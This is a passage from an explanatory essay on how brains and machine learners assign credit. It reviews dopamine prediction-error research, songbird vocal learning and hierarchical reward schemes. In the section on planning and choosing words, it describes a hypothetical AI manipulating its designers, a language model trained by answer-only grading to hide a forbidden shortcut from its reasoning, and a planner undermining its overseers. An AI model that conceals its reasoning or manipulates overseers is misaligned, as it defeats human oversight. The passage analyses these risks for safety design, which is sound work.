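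One older result complicates any simple equation of dopamine with reinforcement. Montague and Berns discuss rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own ventral tegmental area. The first presses released large bursts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral (lower) striatum. The bursts soon became undetectable, but the rats kept pressing, so dopamine bursts in that region can't have been the only thing that sustained the behaviour.

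### How one signal could teach many targets

The anatomy of dopamine fibres makes a broadcast plausible. A relatively small number of neurons supplies a large part of the forebrain, and a single fibre can branch through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, so a neuron could hardly send a separate signal to each of its targets. Some of the dopamine also drifts beyond the junctions where the fibre releases it, which makes the signal even less specific.

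Dopamine may not need to send a separate signal to each connection. Montague and Berns give the same learning rule that the café robot's gripping module used, but for each connection between neurons. A connection's eligibility is the recent activity of its input. Suppose a rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets a pellet, and that the error is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1. In the ventral striatum, a connection that was active during the tone grows by 0.08, so the tone comes to predict more reward. Higher up in the striatum, a connection that links the tone to pressing also grows by 0.08, so the rat becomes more likely to press. A connection that carries information about a light does not change, because the light was off.

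So the same number improves a prediction in one place and an action in another. Reinforcement-learning theorists call the part that learns predictions the critic and the part that learns actions the actor. As with the café robot, the error is rich feedback for the critic and a coarse signal for the actor. If the reward comes after a delay, the connection also needs a trace of its activity that lasts until the reward arrives.

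This scheme has the same noise problem as any broadcast. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett says that learning through broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and connections get essentially one signal.

### Different errors in different neurons

In 1997, a sizeable minority of the recorded dopamine neurons already did not fit the theory. Dudhabhate and Costa report that later work found genetic differences between dopamine neurons that project to different regions, and many activity patterns that look nothing like reward errors. The classic pattern is clearest in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest version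 of the theory rules out.

Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, argues that the dopamine response to reward prediction errors is more uniform. On this view, it is brief and stereotyped, and differs between neurons in only one parameter. Schultz describes the varied activity that accompanies movement as slower and weaker, and finds it unclear how coding prediction errors could produce that variety.

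The feature-specific error model offers an answer. As *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) summarises it, different dopamine neurons compute errors from different features of the situation, depending on the inputs they receive. Let φᵢ be the strength of feature i, such as the animal's position or the number of objects on its left, and let wᵢ be the weight of that feature in predicting reward. The value of the situation is V = Σ wᵢφᵢ. With N features, the neurons for feature i compute

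δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ),

where φᵢ′ is the feature's new strength. Adding up all N errors gives r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the classic error.

For example, suppose that γ is 1 and that two features contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the value, until a new object changes their contributions to 0.5 and 0.1. One group of neurons has an error of +0.2 and the other −0.1, so single-cell recordings would show opposite responses to the same event. The errors add up to +0.1, which is the rise in value from 0.5 to 0.6. If a reward of 1 follows and the trial ends, each group receives half the reward, and the errors are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Their sum is 0.4, the reward of 1 minus the expected 0.6.

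The evidence for the model comes from recordings of 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and earned water by turning towards the side on which they had seen more towers. On the way down the maze, some neurons responded to the direction of view, some to position and some to towers on one side, but at the end they responded to reward in much the same way. A simulated learner with 64 features, trained on a similar maze, showed the same pattern. The model also predicted a larger response to a tower on the side that already had more towers than to one on the other side, because only the first raises the chance of a correct turn. A new analysis of the mouse recordings confirmed this, which shows that the neurons were doing more than detecting towers.

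The source of such responses is uncertain. *Pre-existing visual responses* found visual dopamine signals in the dorsomedial (upper and inner) striatum. This fits the feature-specific model, but the signals could instead originate in the superior colliculus, a midbrain centre for orienting towards stimuli.

This variety makes the teaching signal richer only if the return path to the striatum keeps the errors at least partly separate. If the branching fibres mix the errors thoroughly, each target receives their sum, which is still one number. If the mixing is incomplete, different regions receive different errors, which should affect behaviour. A cue that already predicts food would then block learning about a second cue only when the two share an error signal. For example, a sight and a sound whose errors reach separate regions would not block each other.

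### Separate errors for food and water

The feature-specific model splits the error by features of the situation but keeps a single reward, whereas *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward itself. The paper starts from an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When researchers put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats went straight to the salt lever. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would have to taste the salt water again before its stored value for that lever could rise.

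In the Reward Bases model, each type of reward rᵢ has its own value and its own error,

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s),

and the animal combines the values only when it needs them, as V = Σ mᵢVᵢ, where mᵢ is its current need for that type. Suppose one lever has values of 0.8 for food and 0.3 for water, and another has 0.2 and 0.9. A hungry animal with needs of 1 for food and 0.2 for water scores the levers at 0.86 and 0.38. If the needs are reversed, the scores become 0.46 and 0.94, and the preference switches without any new learning.

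Millidge and colleagues showed in simulations that the model reproduces the rats' behaviour. To look for separate errors in the brain, they reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which had learned that five pictures predicted different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the pictures that predicted food and others to those that predicted fluid, although subjective value also affected the responses. They called the test preliminary and knew of no other published data suitable for it. A sample of 19 neurons from one animal is too small to establish how dopamine neurons in general respond to different kinds of reward.

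Separate prediction errors for food and water carry more information than their sum, because they show which set of predictions needs to change. They do not solve the rest of the structural credit assignment problem. A thirsty rat that presses the wrong lever gets a negative water error whether it misheard the cue or chose badly, so the error does not show which process failed.

### A teaching signal without reward

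In a third departure from the classic account, the teaching signal does not involve reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, its rear end. They trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go to a port on one side if the tones were mostly high and on the other if they were mostly low. A correct choice earned water. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum in seven.

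Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it hardly responded to the outcome. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the dopamine signal in the tail encodes an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse has gone left half the time after a high tone, going left again produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the mouse goes left nine times in ten, the error for going left is 0.1.

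Several results support this interpretation. The response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning did not account for most of the decline. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement evoked more dopamine. An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change the response.

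The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat the stimulated choice after the same kind of sound. The stimulation did not bias choices on the stimulated trials themselves, so its effect came from learning. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect, and the mice did not come to prefer or avoid places where they received it. When the team destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail, the mice learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance.

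An error signal that reinforces whatever an animal did can't identify the right action. In the team's computer model, a learner with only action errors kept choosing at random because it strengthened left and right choices equally. A learner with only reward errors mastered the task, and one with both mastered it faster. The reward system first made the correct choice more common, and the action system then turned it into a habit. The mice showed a similar order. Inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly about 65% of the time.

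The tail may receive more than one kind of error. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons might carry the two signals.

An action prediction error can train one part of the brain without evaluating it, by letting that part copy what another part has learned from reward. The error contains no evaluation, and it is expressed in terms specific to the circuit that uses it, which links sounds to movements. It therefore fits poorly with the argument that a shared signal should be an evaluation and little more. But it does not contradict that argument, which is about signals that suit every module, because the circuit receives the error locally.

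### Errors about neutral sounds

Dopamine neurons also respond to changes that leave the amount of reward the same. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that neurons in the rat ventral tegmental area fired both when an expected reward contained extra drops and when its flavour changed. But flavour is a property of a reward, so a more elaborate theory of reward errors might account for the result.

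Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, took reward out of the first stage of learning. They used a procedure called sensory preconditioning, with four sounds, A, B, C and D, each lasting ten seconds:

1. In two sessions, rats heard A followed by B, and C followed by D, six times each per session. They received no food.
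2. In six further sessions, B came before two sugar pellets and D came before nothing.
3. In a final test, the rats heard A and C without food.

Food never followed A, so a rat that goes to the food port when it hears A must have learned in the first stage that A predicts B, and combined this with what it later learned about B.

The main analysis covered 14 rats with dopamine sensors in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. The team had operated on 24 rats but excluded three that lost their head implants and seven that did not distinguish B from D clearly enough in the reminder trials of the final test.

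During the first stage, all four sounds initially evoked similar bursts of dopamine, which shrank with repetition. Novelty alone would explain the shrinking, but not why the responses to B and D, which the preceding sound predicted, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C. This happened in both regions, though more slowly in the dorsomedial striatum.

Two smaller experiments, both in the nucleus accumbens, tested whether prediction was responsible. With five new rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds after three trials of the third session, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, although the rats had heard those sounds as often as the others. With another six rats, the researchers swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Every sound was familiar and another sound still preceded B and D, yet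 the dopamine response to B and D rose again. The response took a second or more to develop, perhaps because the rats needed time to recognise that the sound was the wrong one. The rats had evidently learned which sound to expect, not just that another sound was coming.

The same recording sites showed ordinary reward errors in the second stage. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal across different kinds of information. They consider the objection that new sounds might themselves be rewarding, but argue that the responses to A and C should then have grown with training, as the response to B did once B predicted food.

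The results of the final test were less clear. Six of the 14 rats served as controls, and they visited the food port more during A than during C, as expected if they had inferred that A might lead to food. However, their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. This surprised the researchers, because an earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more for A. In the other eight rats, the researchers had inhibited part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps animals make such inferences. Those rats did not distinguish A from C in their behaviour, and A evoked less dopamine in their nucleus accumbens than in that of the controls. The evidence for the first-stage result, which appeared in three separate groups of rats, is much stronger than the evidence linking dopamine to inference.

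A general teaching signal both supports and weakens the argument for content-poor broadcasts. If one target receives the same burst of dopamine after an unexpected pellet and after an unexpected siren, the burst contains even less information than a reward error, because it shows only that some prediction failed. Each circuit would have to supply the rest from its own activity, which is consistent with the argument. The brain needs a detailed expectation to compute the error, and the swap experiment shows that the computation depends on which sound was expected, but the burst need not convey that detail.

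Such a signal is no longer an evaluation, which some modules need. An actor trained on surprise alone would learn to repeat whatever it did just before a surprise. If the café robot's broadcast error rose whenever a door slammed unexpectedly, for example, the gripping module would strengthen whatever change in force it had just made. Yet rats do not learn to work for sounds like those in the first stage, a point Costa and colleagues use to argue that the sounds had no value. Something must therefore keep these errors from reinforcing actions. The responses may be too small, other signals may determine when a circuit is ready to learn, or the pattern across many dopamine neurons may distinguish one sort of error from another.

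If that last possibility is right, dopamine is a detailed signal that looks coarse because the sensor measures only the total around the tip of an optical fibre. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right, but it does give good reason to doubt that dopamine in these regions always encodes only reward.

### Signals for individual neurons in the cortex

Even on the most generous interpretation, dopamine signals are not nearly varied enough to give each neuron its own correction, as backpropagation does. To look for such individual corrections in the cortex, an experimenter has to know which neurons should become more active and which less, and in ordinary tasks nobody knows this. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the task's rules themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface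 task*, a preprint of work that *Nature* published in February 2026.

In each of six mice, researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer subtracted the average activity of the "minus" group from that of the "plus" group and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. If the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds, the mouse got sugar water. The researchers initially set the target so that ordinary fluctuations would reach it about half the time. Over 14 days the mice improved, mainly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons. In the last six days they succeeded on about 80% of trials.

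The researchers looked for teaching signals in the upper dendrites, the branches through which these neurons receive much of their input from other areas. Activity in a neuron's dendrites and cell body usually rises together. For each neuron, they plotted the size of dendritic events against the size of the accompanying events near the cell body and fitted a straight line. An event's distance above or below that line shows how much more or less active the dendrite was than expected from the cell body's activity.

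As the pattern approached the target, this measure changed in opposite directions in the two groups. If all the neurons had received the same teaching signal, it should have changed in the same direction in both. Dendritic signals were relatively strong in plus neurons and relatively weak in minus neurons when the pattern was moving towards the target, and the reverse was true when it was moving away. All six mice showed the effect, but the average difference between the groups was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations in each case. The signal followed the change in the error instead of the error itself, unlike in standard backpropagation.

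In a second group of mice, researchers used light during the task to activate inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the dendrites. These mice showed no difference between plus and minus neurons and did not learn the task. Late in training they succeeded on 56% of trials, not significantly above chance.

The light did much more than remove a teaching signal, which weakens the result. In the team's tests, it cut the rate of events near the cell body by nearly four-fifths. The researchers had recalibrated the task with the light on, so the target was still within reach, but the mice had far less neural activity with which to explore or control the display, which may be why they failed to learn. A decisive test would remove the difference between the two groups' dendritic signals without changing the neurons' overall activity.

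A task with eight to ten neurons can show that the cortex is able to send neighbouring cells different signals according to their roles. The researchers assigned the roles at random and the two groups were intermingled, so neither the location nor the type of neuron explains the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain's only teaching signal is a single broadcast.

The task can't show that every neuron in the cortex gets its own correction. It gave neurons only two roles, so the results distinguish two directions of change but not a graded error for each cell. The screen also gave the mice continuous information about the error, which few natural tasks do. The researchers found the same opposite patterns in neurons that did not control the display but whose activity rose and fell with that of the plus or minus group. The signals may therefore go to groups of neurons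 that tend to fire together. This would require fewer separate signals than correcting each neuron individually, but it would give credit to cells that had not contributed to the result.

Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from, but suggest dopamine as one possibility to investigate. They also leave open how far the dendritic activity guides lasting changes in connections, rather than helping the neurons with the task at that moment. If further work confirms that the signals drive learning, the brain probably uses both methods, sending broadcasts to some circuits and more detailed corrections to others.

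### Teaching signals and a common currency

The brain must put food, water and safety on one scale if a single reward error is to cover all three. Many neuroscientists have also proposed that animals use such a scale to choose. Montague and Berns argue that an animal deciding whether to chase new prey or keep eating its last kill has no natural way to compare the two, so its nervous system must convert them into an internal currency. They suggest that circuits linking the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum make this conversion.

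This claim differs from the one about teaching, because a common currency is used to compare options before a choice, while a teaching signal depends on how the outcome compares with what was expected, which is known only after the event.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not usually choose by computing values. They define a value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to all kinds of goods and does not depend on what else is available. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but the effort is often unnecessary. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out the value of either, and a person who needs to travel can choose the car in the same way.

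Simple rules can also explain much of what people choose, such as comparing the options on one dimension and moving to the next only if the first does not decide between them. Some people consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of fixed values can produce. Different ways of measuring how much someone values a thing also give inconsistent results, which would be surprising if the brain simply looked up a stored number.

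Activity in several brain areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, rises with value. Hayden and Niv argue that this correlation does not show that neurons encode value, because attention, vigour and action planning also increase with value. They propose instead that animals often learn directly what to do in each situation. They concede that reinforcement learning needs a common scale to add up rewards, but the values it computes need not have the properties that economists require.

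Either claim can be true without the other. A network trained by REINFORCE has a single teaching signal but no common scale for comparing options, because it never stores their values. The Reward Bases model computes a separate error for each type of reward, yet it compares options on a common scale according to current needs. The behavior of the salt-deprived rats does not settle the question, because a rule such as "when short of salt, go where the salt was" would have sent them to the same lever.

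## Songbirds, and why some parts need a different reward or none

Even a brain with a good scale for comparing food, water and safety could have problems if it sends the same reward to every part. The same event may need to bring one part a high reward and another a low one, and some parts may learn badly from any reward.

### A bird that should practise more when it sings badly

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes illustrates the first problem with a bird that learns from reward and has an inborn circuit that grades its song. For the bird to learn to sing better, the reward should rise with the grade. But the bird also has to divide its day between practising and looking for food, and it needs more practice when it sings worse. For that decision, a worse song should make practice more rewarding.

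Suppose song quality, q, runs from 0 to 1, and an hour of foraging brings a reward of 0.5. If an hour of practice brings q, a beginner at 0.2 goes foraging and an expert at 0.9 practises all day, although the beginner needs the practice more. If practice brings 1 − q instead, the beginner gets 0.8 and practises while the expert gets 0.1 and forages, but the circuit that controls the voice learns to sing badly.

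Byrnes considers rewarding improvement, but a bird that improves slowly would then find practice hardly worthwhile, even though it should keep practicing. Rewarding the bird for wanting to sing well would require genes that could identify a complicated thought, which the bird may not be able to have. Byrnes's solution still uses single numbers as signals, but sends q to the circuit that controls the voice and 1 − q to the circuit that allocates time.

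A more elaborate shared number would also work for a short-sighted learner. If q̄ is the bird's recent average quality, the broadcast could be (q − q̄) + (1 − q̄). A beginner who averages 0.2 gets 0.9 for a song of quality 0.3 and 0.7 for one of quality 0.1, so the voice circuit learns to improve. Practice gives this beginner 0.8 on average, which is more than foraging gives, but it gives an expert who averages 0.9 only 0.1. However, a learner that looks far enough ahead would have an incentive to stay mediocre, because improving lowers its later rewards. With separate signals, the voice circuit doesn't have that incentive, because it never receives the 1 − q.

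### Dopamine in the song circuit

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises until its own song matches. According to Nautilus' *What Birdsong Says About Motivation* (2025), it may repeat the song up to 10,000 times a day without any obvious reward.

Fee and Goldberg (2011), in *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird*, proposed a circuit that could learn this way. As Byrnes describes it in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an area called HVC tracks the position in the song, and another called LMAN varies the sounds. Both connect to Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song. HVC sends its timing signal widely through Area X, while each part of LMAN connects narrowly to it and gets a signal back. The circuit can therefore record which variation the bird tried at which moment. If a finch happens to sing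 the third syllable 10 hertz higher and a positive error follows, the circuit can favour a higher pitch at that syllable alone. In Fee and Goldberg's account, slower changes downstream then make the improvement permanent.

In *A synaptic locus of song learning* (2026), Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues later tested part of this account. They manipulated particular sets of connections in young finches and found that those between the cortex-like areas and the basal ganglia drive rapid changes in song, which took hours to consolidate.

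The circuit needs an error signal about song. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues looked for one in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), recording 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 finches. A computer distorted a chosen syllable slightly less than half the time by playing a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it. In 17 neurons, firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, the same neurons' firing rose by 77% at the moment the distortion would have come. The team confirmed that 14 of the recorded neurons projected to Area X, and 13 of those responded to errors.

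In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20%. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the prediction errors for clean syllables should be 0.49 and 0.20. Firing after clean syllables rose by 67% and 22%, roughly in that proportion. The errors for distorted syllables should be −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by about 60% in both cases. Dopamine neurons in mammals also only weakly reflect the size of negative errors.

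When Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings of distorted and clean songs to finches that were not singing, the neurons responded to both alike. The error therefore depends on comparing the sound with what the bird was trying to sing, not simply on a dislike of the noise.

Those experiments used adult birds and artificial mistakes. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed 25 syllables in six young finches from day 61 to day 100, without interfering with what the birds heard. The researchers compared each attempt with the adult version the bird eventually settled on. Dopamine in Area X was higher after attempts that came closer to that version than the previous 11 had, and lower after attempts that fell further away. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to change in the direction associated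 with high dopamine. This is consistent with reinforcement, although a correlation can't establish that the dopamine caused the change.

### The same noise as punishment and reward

*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg, 2018) reports the most direct test of whether a single reward trains every part of the bird. The researchers used a short burst of noise and a flash of strobe light, and made each depend on either the pitch of a syllable or which of two perches the bird chose.

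| Stimulus | Effect on pitch | Effect on choice of perch |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Moved 8.8 Hz a day away from the pitch that triggered it | 86% of perch time on the noisy perch |
| Strobe light | No detectable change | 74% of perch time on the other perch |

The same noise acted as a punishment for song and a reward for perch choice, while the light acted as a punishment only for perch choice. The birds preferred the noisy perch even while they sang, so a single broadcast signal can't explain the noise results by treating noise as bad during singing and good at other times. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that the birds may prefer noise because silence can mean isolation and danger to a social bird.

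The separation is incomplete, however. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured dopamine in Area X and in a neighbouring part of the striatum outside the song system. Song errors affected dopamine at all 19 recording sites in Area X, but at only two of nine in the neighbouring area. Water rewards raised dopamine in both areas, so they might also reinforce whatever note the bird had just sung.

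Timing probably limits the damage. Murdoch and colleagues cite evidence that feedback must arrive within 100 milliseconds to change a syllable, and few drinks follow a note that closely. Roeser and colleagues also found weaker dopamine responses to water cues while birds sang. Even a reward signal sent to one specific part can change in meaning when the animal's priorities change. When a male sang to a female, the dopamine signals for song errors in Area X shrank by about half, and her calls during his song produced bursts of dopamine there instead.

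Byrnes writes that evolution found exactly the two-reward solution. These experiments support the half of that claim about the voice. None of them measured a signal that makes practice more rewarding when the song is worse. The error in Area X is a poor candidate, because an error relative to recent performance averages about zero whether the bird sings well or badly. Singing may simply be rewarding in itself. Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, found that inputs from the song-production system add to the midbrain's signal in raising dopamine in Area X during singing. That might keep a young bird practising without its brain having to calculate how much practice it needs.

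### How a bird could build its own error signal

No inborn circuit can contain the right answer for a finch, since each bird copies a particular tutor. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, modelled how the bird could construct the grading circuit by listening:

1. While the young bird hears its tutor, a network in the hearing areas receives the sound together with timing signals from HVC.
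2. The connections change so that the network learns to cancel the tutor's song, leaving little activity when the expected sound arrives at the expected time.
3. When the bird later sings, a good copy cancels too, but a wrong note leaves activity behind.

The remaining activity is a rich error signal, because different mistakes activate different neurons. For the reinforcement-learning stage, however, the model uses only the average activity r̄. The prediction error for syllable s is

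δ = −c r̄ − V(s),

where c is a constant and V(s) is the expected score. If the usual vocal setting is μ and the bird tried a, the setting changes by αδ(a − μ). This is the same rule as the café robot's, with a − μ as the eligibility. In simulation, it learned to copy a tutor's syllables within 2,500 trials.

Averaging over neurons can lose information about mistakes. Gong and colleagues tried four versions of their model that learned at different connections. In one, individual neurons responded to mistakes but their average hardly changed, and the simulated bird learned slowly and copied only some syllables. The version that best matched recordings from real finches learned through connections to and from inhibitory neurons, and its average did rise with errors. The model treats each syllable as a unit and greatly simplifies hearing, so it shows that such a mechanism could work, not that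 finches use it.

### The camper and the spider

A different problem arises in parts that report on the world. In Byrnes's example, a designer rebuilds a human brain so that backpropagation can reach every connection. Whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts the whole brain to make that bad signal rarer. Ned is camping in the outback when a scuttling noise wakes him, and he opens his eyes to see a huge spider rushing at him. The adjustment makes camping there less appealing, as the designer intended. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

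Better credit assignment would not help here. Suppose the chance of the bad signal is the product

P(camping) × P(spider nearby) × P(eyes open) × P(recognising it).

Cutting any one of these factors by a tenth cuts the signal by a tenth. Backpropagation would correctly calculate that recognising fewer spiders reduces the signal as effectively as camping less often. But only camping less often reduces the number of spiders Ned meets, so the mistake is giving the visual system the goal of reducing the signal.

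The source of the reward matters. If the café owner deducts a point for each broken glass, a vision module can't raise the reward by failing to detect broken glass. But if the robot deducts the point whenever its own camera detects broken glass, the module can. Ned's case is like the second, because the bad signal depends on his own recognition of the spider.

Demski's suggested protected predictive part is meant to avoid this fault, so that the part that learns to act can rely on its predictions. If the robot's predictive part were rewarded for predicting good outcomes, it might learn to estimate the value of every situation as 1. A wobble halfway across the room would then no longer lower the estimate from 0.8 to 0.1, and the gripping module would get no warning before the crash.

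Demski finds the arrangement unsatisfying. A predictor with limited computing power has to concentrate on what matters, which depends on the learner's goals. But letting those goals influence prediction risks the corruption the division was meant to prevent.

One possible compromise is to reward the choice of what to look at and train the resulting description only for accuracy. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggests that part of the visual system gets its own reward for finding important things, whether good or bad. Visual attention would then be rewarded for spotting a lion in the grass, even though the sighting would count as bad for the planner. This is a conjecture, and Byrnes has since added a notice that the post has important errors, mainly about anatomy. The compromise also protects only the description from the influence of reward, so a reward for attention that favoured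 pleasant sights would bring back the problem of Ned closing his eyes.

### Planning and choosing words

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an advanced AI trying to invent a better solar panel. One part plans, and another chooses what to tell the AI's designers. If a single reward trains both, and the system becomes too keen on solar panels, it may choose words that manipulate people into helping the project. Byrnes therefore proposes a separate reward for the part that chooses words, based purely on clear and honest communication, but offers no detailed plan for it. A shared reward would be enough if designers could shape the system's motives precisely, but Byrnes doubts they will be able to.

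Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer present a similar choice, but here the contamination can run in the other direction. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in a programming task and mentions it in its reasoning half the time. The answer admits the shortcut in 80% of cases when the reasoning mentions it, and in 20% when it doesn't. Graders who see only the answers take off one point for each admission. With the average reward of −0.5 as the baseline, REINFORCE gives reasoning that mentions the shortcut an average credit of −0.3 and reasoning that omits it +0.3. Grading only the answers therefore trains the model to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning too.

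A trainer can block this route by applying the graders' score only to the words of the answer and training the reasoning on whether the program works. But the same weights produce both texts, so a habit of concealment learned in answers may still carry over to the reasoning. Using separate models for reasoning and answering prevents this too, but requires training and running two models. Neither measure makes the reasoning honest if the test of whether the program works rewards the shortcut.

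### Could a clever learner manage with one reward?

One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a capable enough bird would discover the value of practice from just the reward for good singing. If its first minute of song brought 1 unit of reward and its second brought 2, it could extrapolate and keep singing to see how far the trend continued. On this view, separate rewards are a shortcut that evolved because birds have small brains and short lives.

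In the bird example, a beginner who gives up foraging at 0.5 to practise at 0.2 loses 0.3 an hour. If it reaches 0.9 after 50 hours, it has lost at most 15 units, which it makes up in about 38 hours of singing at that level. A far-sighted beginner would therefore practise. But an expert would still prefer singing at 0.9 to foraging at 0.5, so foresight doesn't keep it from practising too much. Preventing that would take another signal, such as hunger, to raise the value of food.

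The reader made a similar argument about the spider, saying that experience would teach an agent to change its behaviour rather than its perceptions. Byrnes answered that no reward can teach this when the perception itself determines the reward, because the distorted perception brings the higher score. The remedy has to come at least partly from how the designer connects the parts. The reader later withdrew most of the objection because it had assumed a perfect external reward.

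Another reader worried that separate rewards create parts that work against each other. Evolution could tune the balance over millions of birds in a fairly stable environment, but the designers of an AI that changes quickly or modifies itself could not. Even in humans, parts of the brain can conflict in an environment it didn't evolve for, as when people freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice to stop themselves spending.

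Byrnes agreed that this could happen but thought such conflict was unavoidable, because training procedures and human overseers already act on an AI without sharing its current goals, and whether they count as parts of the system is arbitrary. In the post itself, Byrnes points out that a person can own a chess program without wanting to give it human goals, so parts with different goals can coexist. That example works because the chess program is too weak to threaten its owner. Byrnes thinks the danger is greatest in the middle of an AI's training, when the planner might be able to undermine the other parts but does not yet have motives to leave them alone. Byrnes suggests instilling good motives early and making it hard for the planner to see or alter the workings of the part that chooses words.

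## Managers that reward workers and rules that pay each other

In the bird example, evolution determines which circuit gets which reward. The parts of a learner can also reward one another. Each reward is still a single number, but it goes to one recipient and comes from a part that ordered or used the recipient's work.

### Local and global reward

In *Local Responsibility*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes a wholesale store whose owner, Alice, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large and profitable order, but the firm can't deliver the radios because they are in short supply. Alice would be justified in punishing Bill, whose job was to check the stock, but it is less clear whether Charles deserves a reward.

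A local scheme rewards anyone who does what their supervisor asked, so Bill rewards Charles. Under a global scheme, Charles gets nothing because only work that serves the top-level goal is rewarded, and his did not.

Minsky sees advantages in both. The local scheme is easy to build, because each reward depends only on a part and its supervisor. It also lets many parts improve at once, regardless of what happens elsewhere. The global scheme needs machinery to trace an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals from each part up to the original goal. It is also slower, because a part that did its job often learns nothing. If radios are in stock only half the time, for example, Charles goes unrewarded for about half of his good orders.

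The global scheme is better when mistakes are dangerous or there is plenty of time. Under it, Charles might eventually learn to check the stock himself, which he has no reason to do under the local scheme because following orders is enough to earn his reward.

Even a reward for serving the top-level goal must depend on the circumstances. Pushing a block aside can help someone build a tower, but a builder who concluded that pushing is useful in general would be unable to finish another tower.

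### A maze run by managers

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, turned the local scheme into an algorithm. Their learner is a strict hierarchy in which managers give commands to the level directly below, and only the lowest level acts on the world. It follows two rules:

- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out its command and for nothing else. The subordinate gets the reward even if the command was a mistake. If it fails to carry out the command, it gets none, even if what it did happened to help the manager.
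- **Information hiding.** A manager knows the state of the world only at the level of detail of its own decisions. Its subordinates do not know what orders it has received, and its superior does not know how it carried them out.

Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and assigned a manager to each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region in one of four directions, or a search for the goal within the current region. Each manager used Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate of how well each action will work in each situation. The situation included the command from the manager above.

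At first the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many moves on impossible commands and on searches in the wrong places. Later it found the goal much faster than Q-learning did. The same happened when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, and tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the advantage appears sooner in more complex mazes. They made little effort to tune either method and advised care in interpreting the comparison.

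The system explored better because it had learned more than one route through reward hiding. Ordinary Q-learning learns only about reaching the current goal, whereas the feudal system also learned to make large moves that this goal did not require. However, every subordinate must learn to obey every command, including useless ones. Hiding information can also make a task impossible to solve if what happens next depends on details that a manager can't see.

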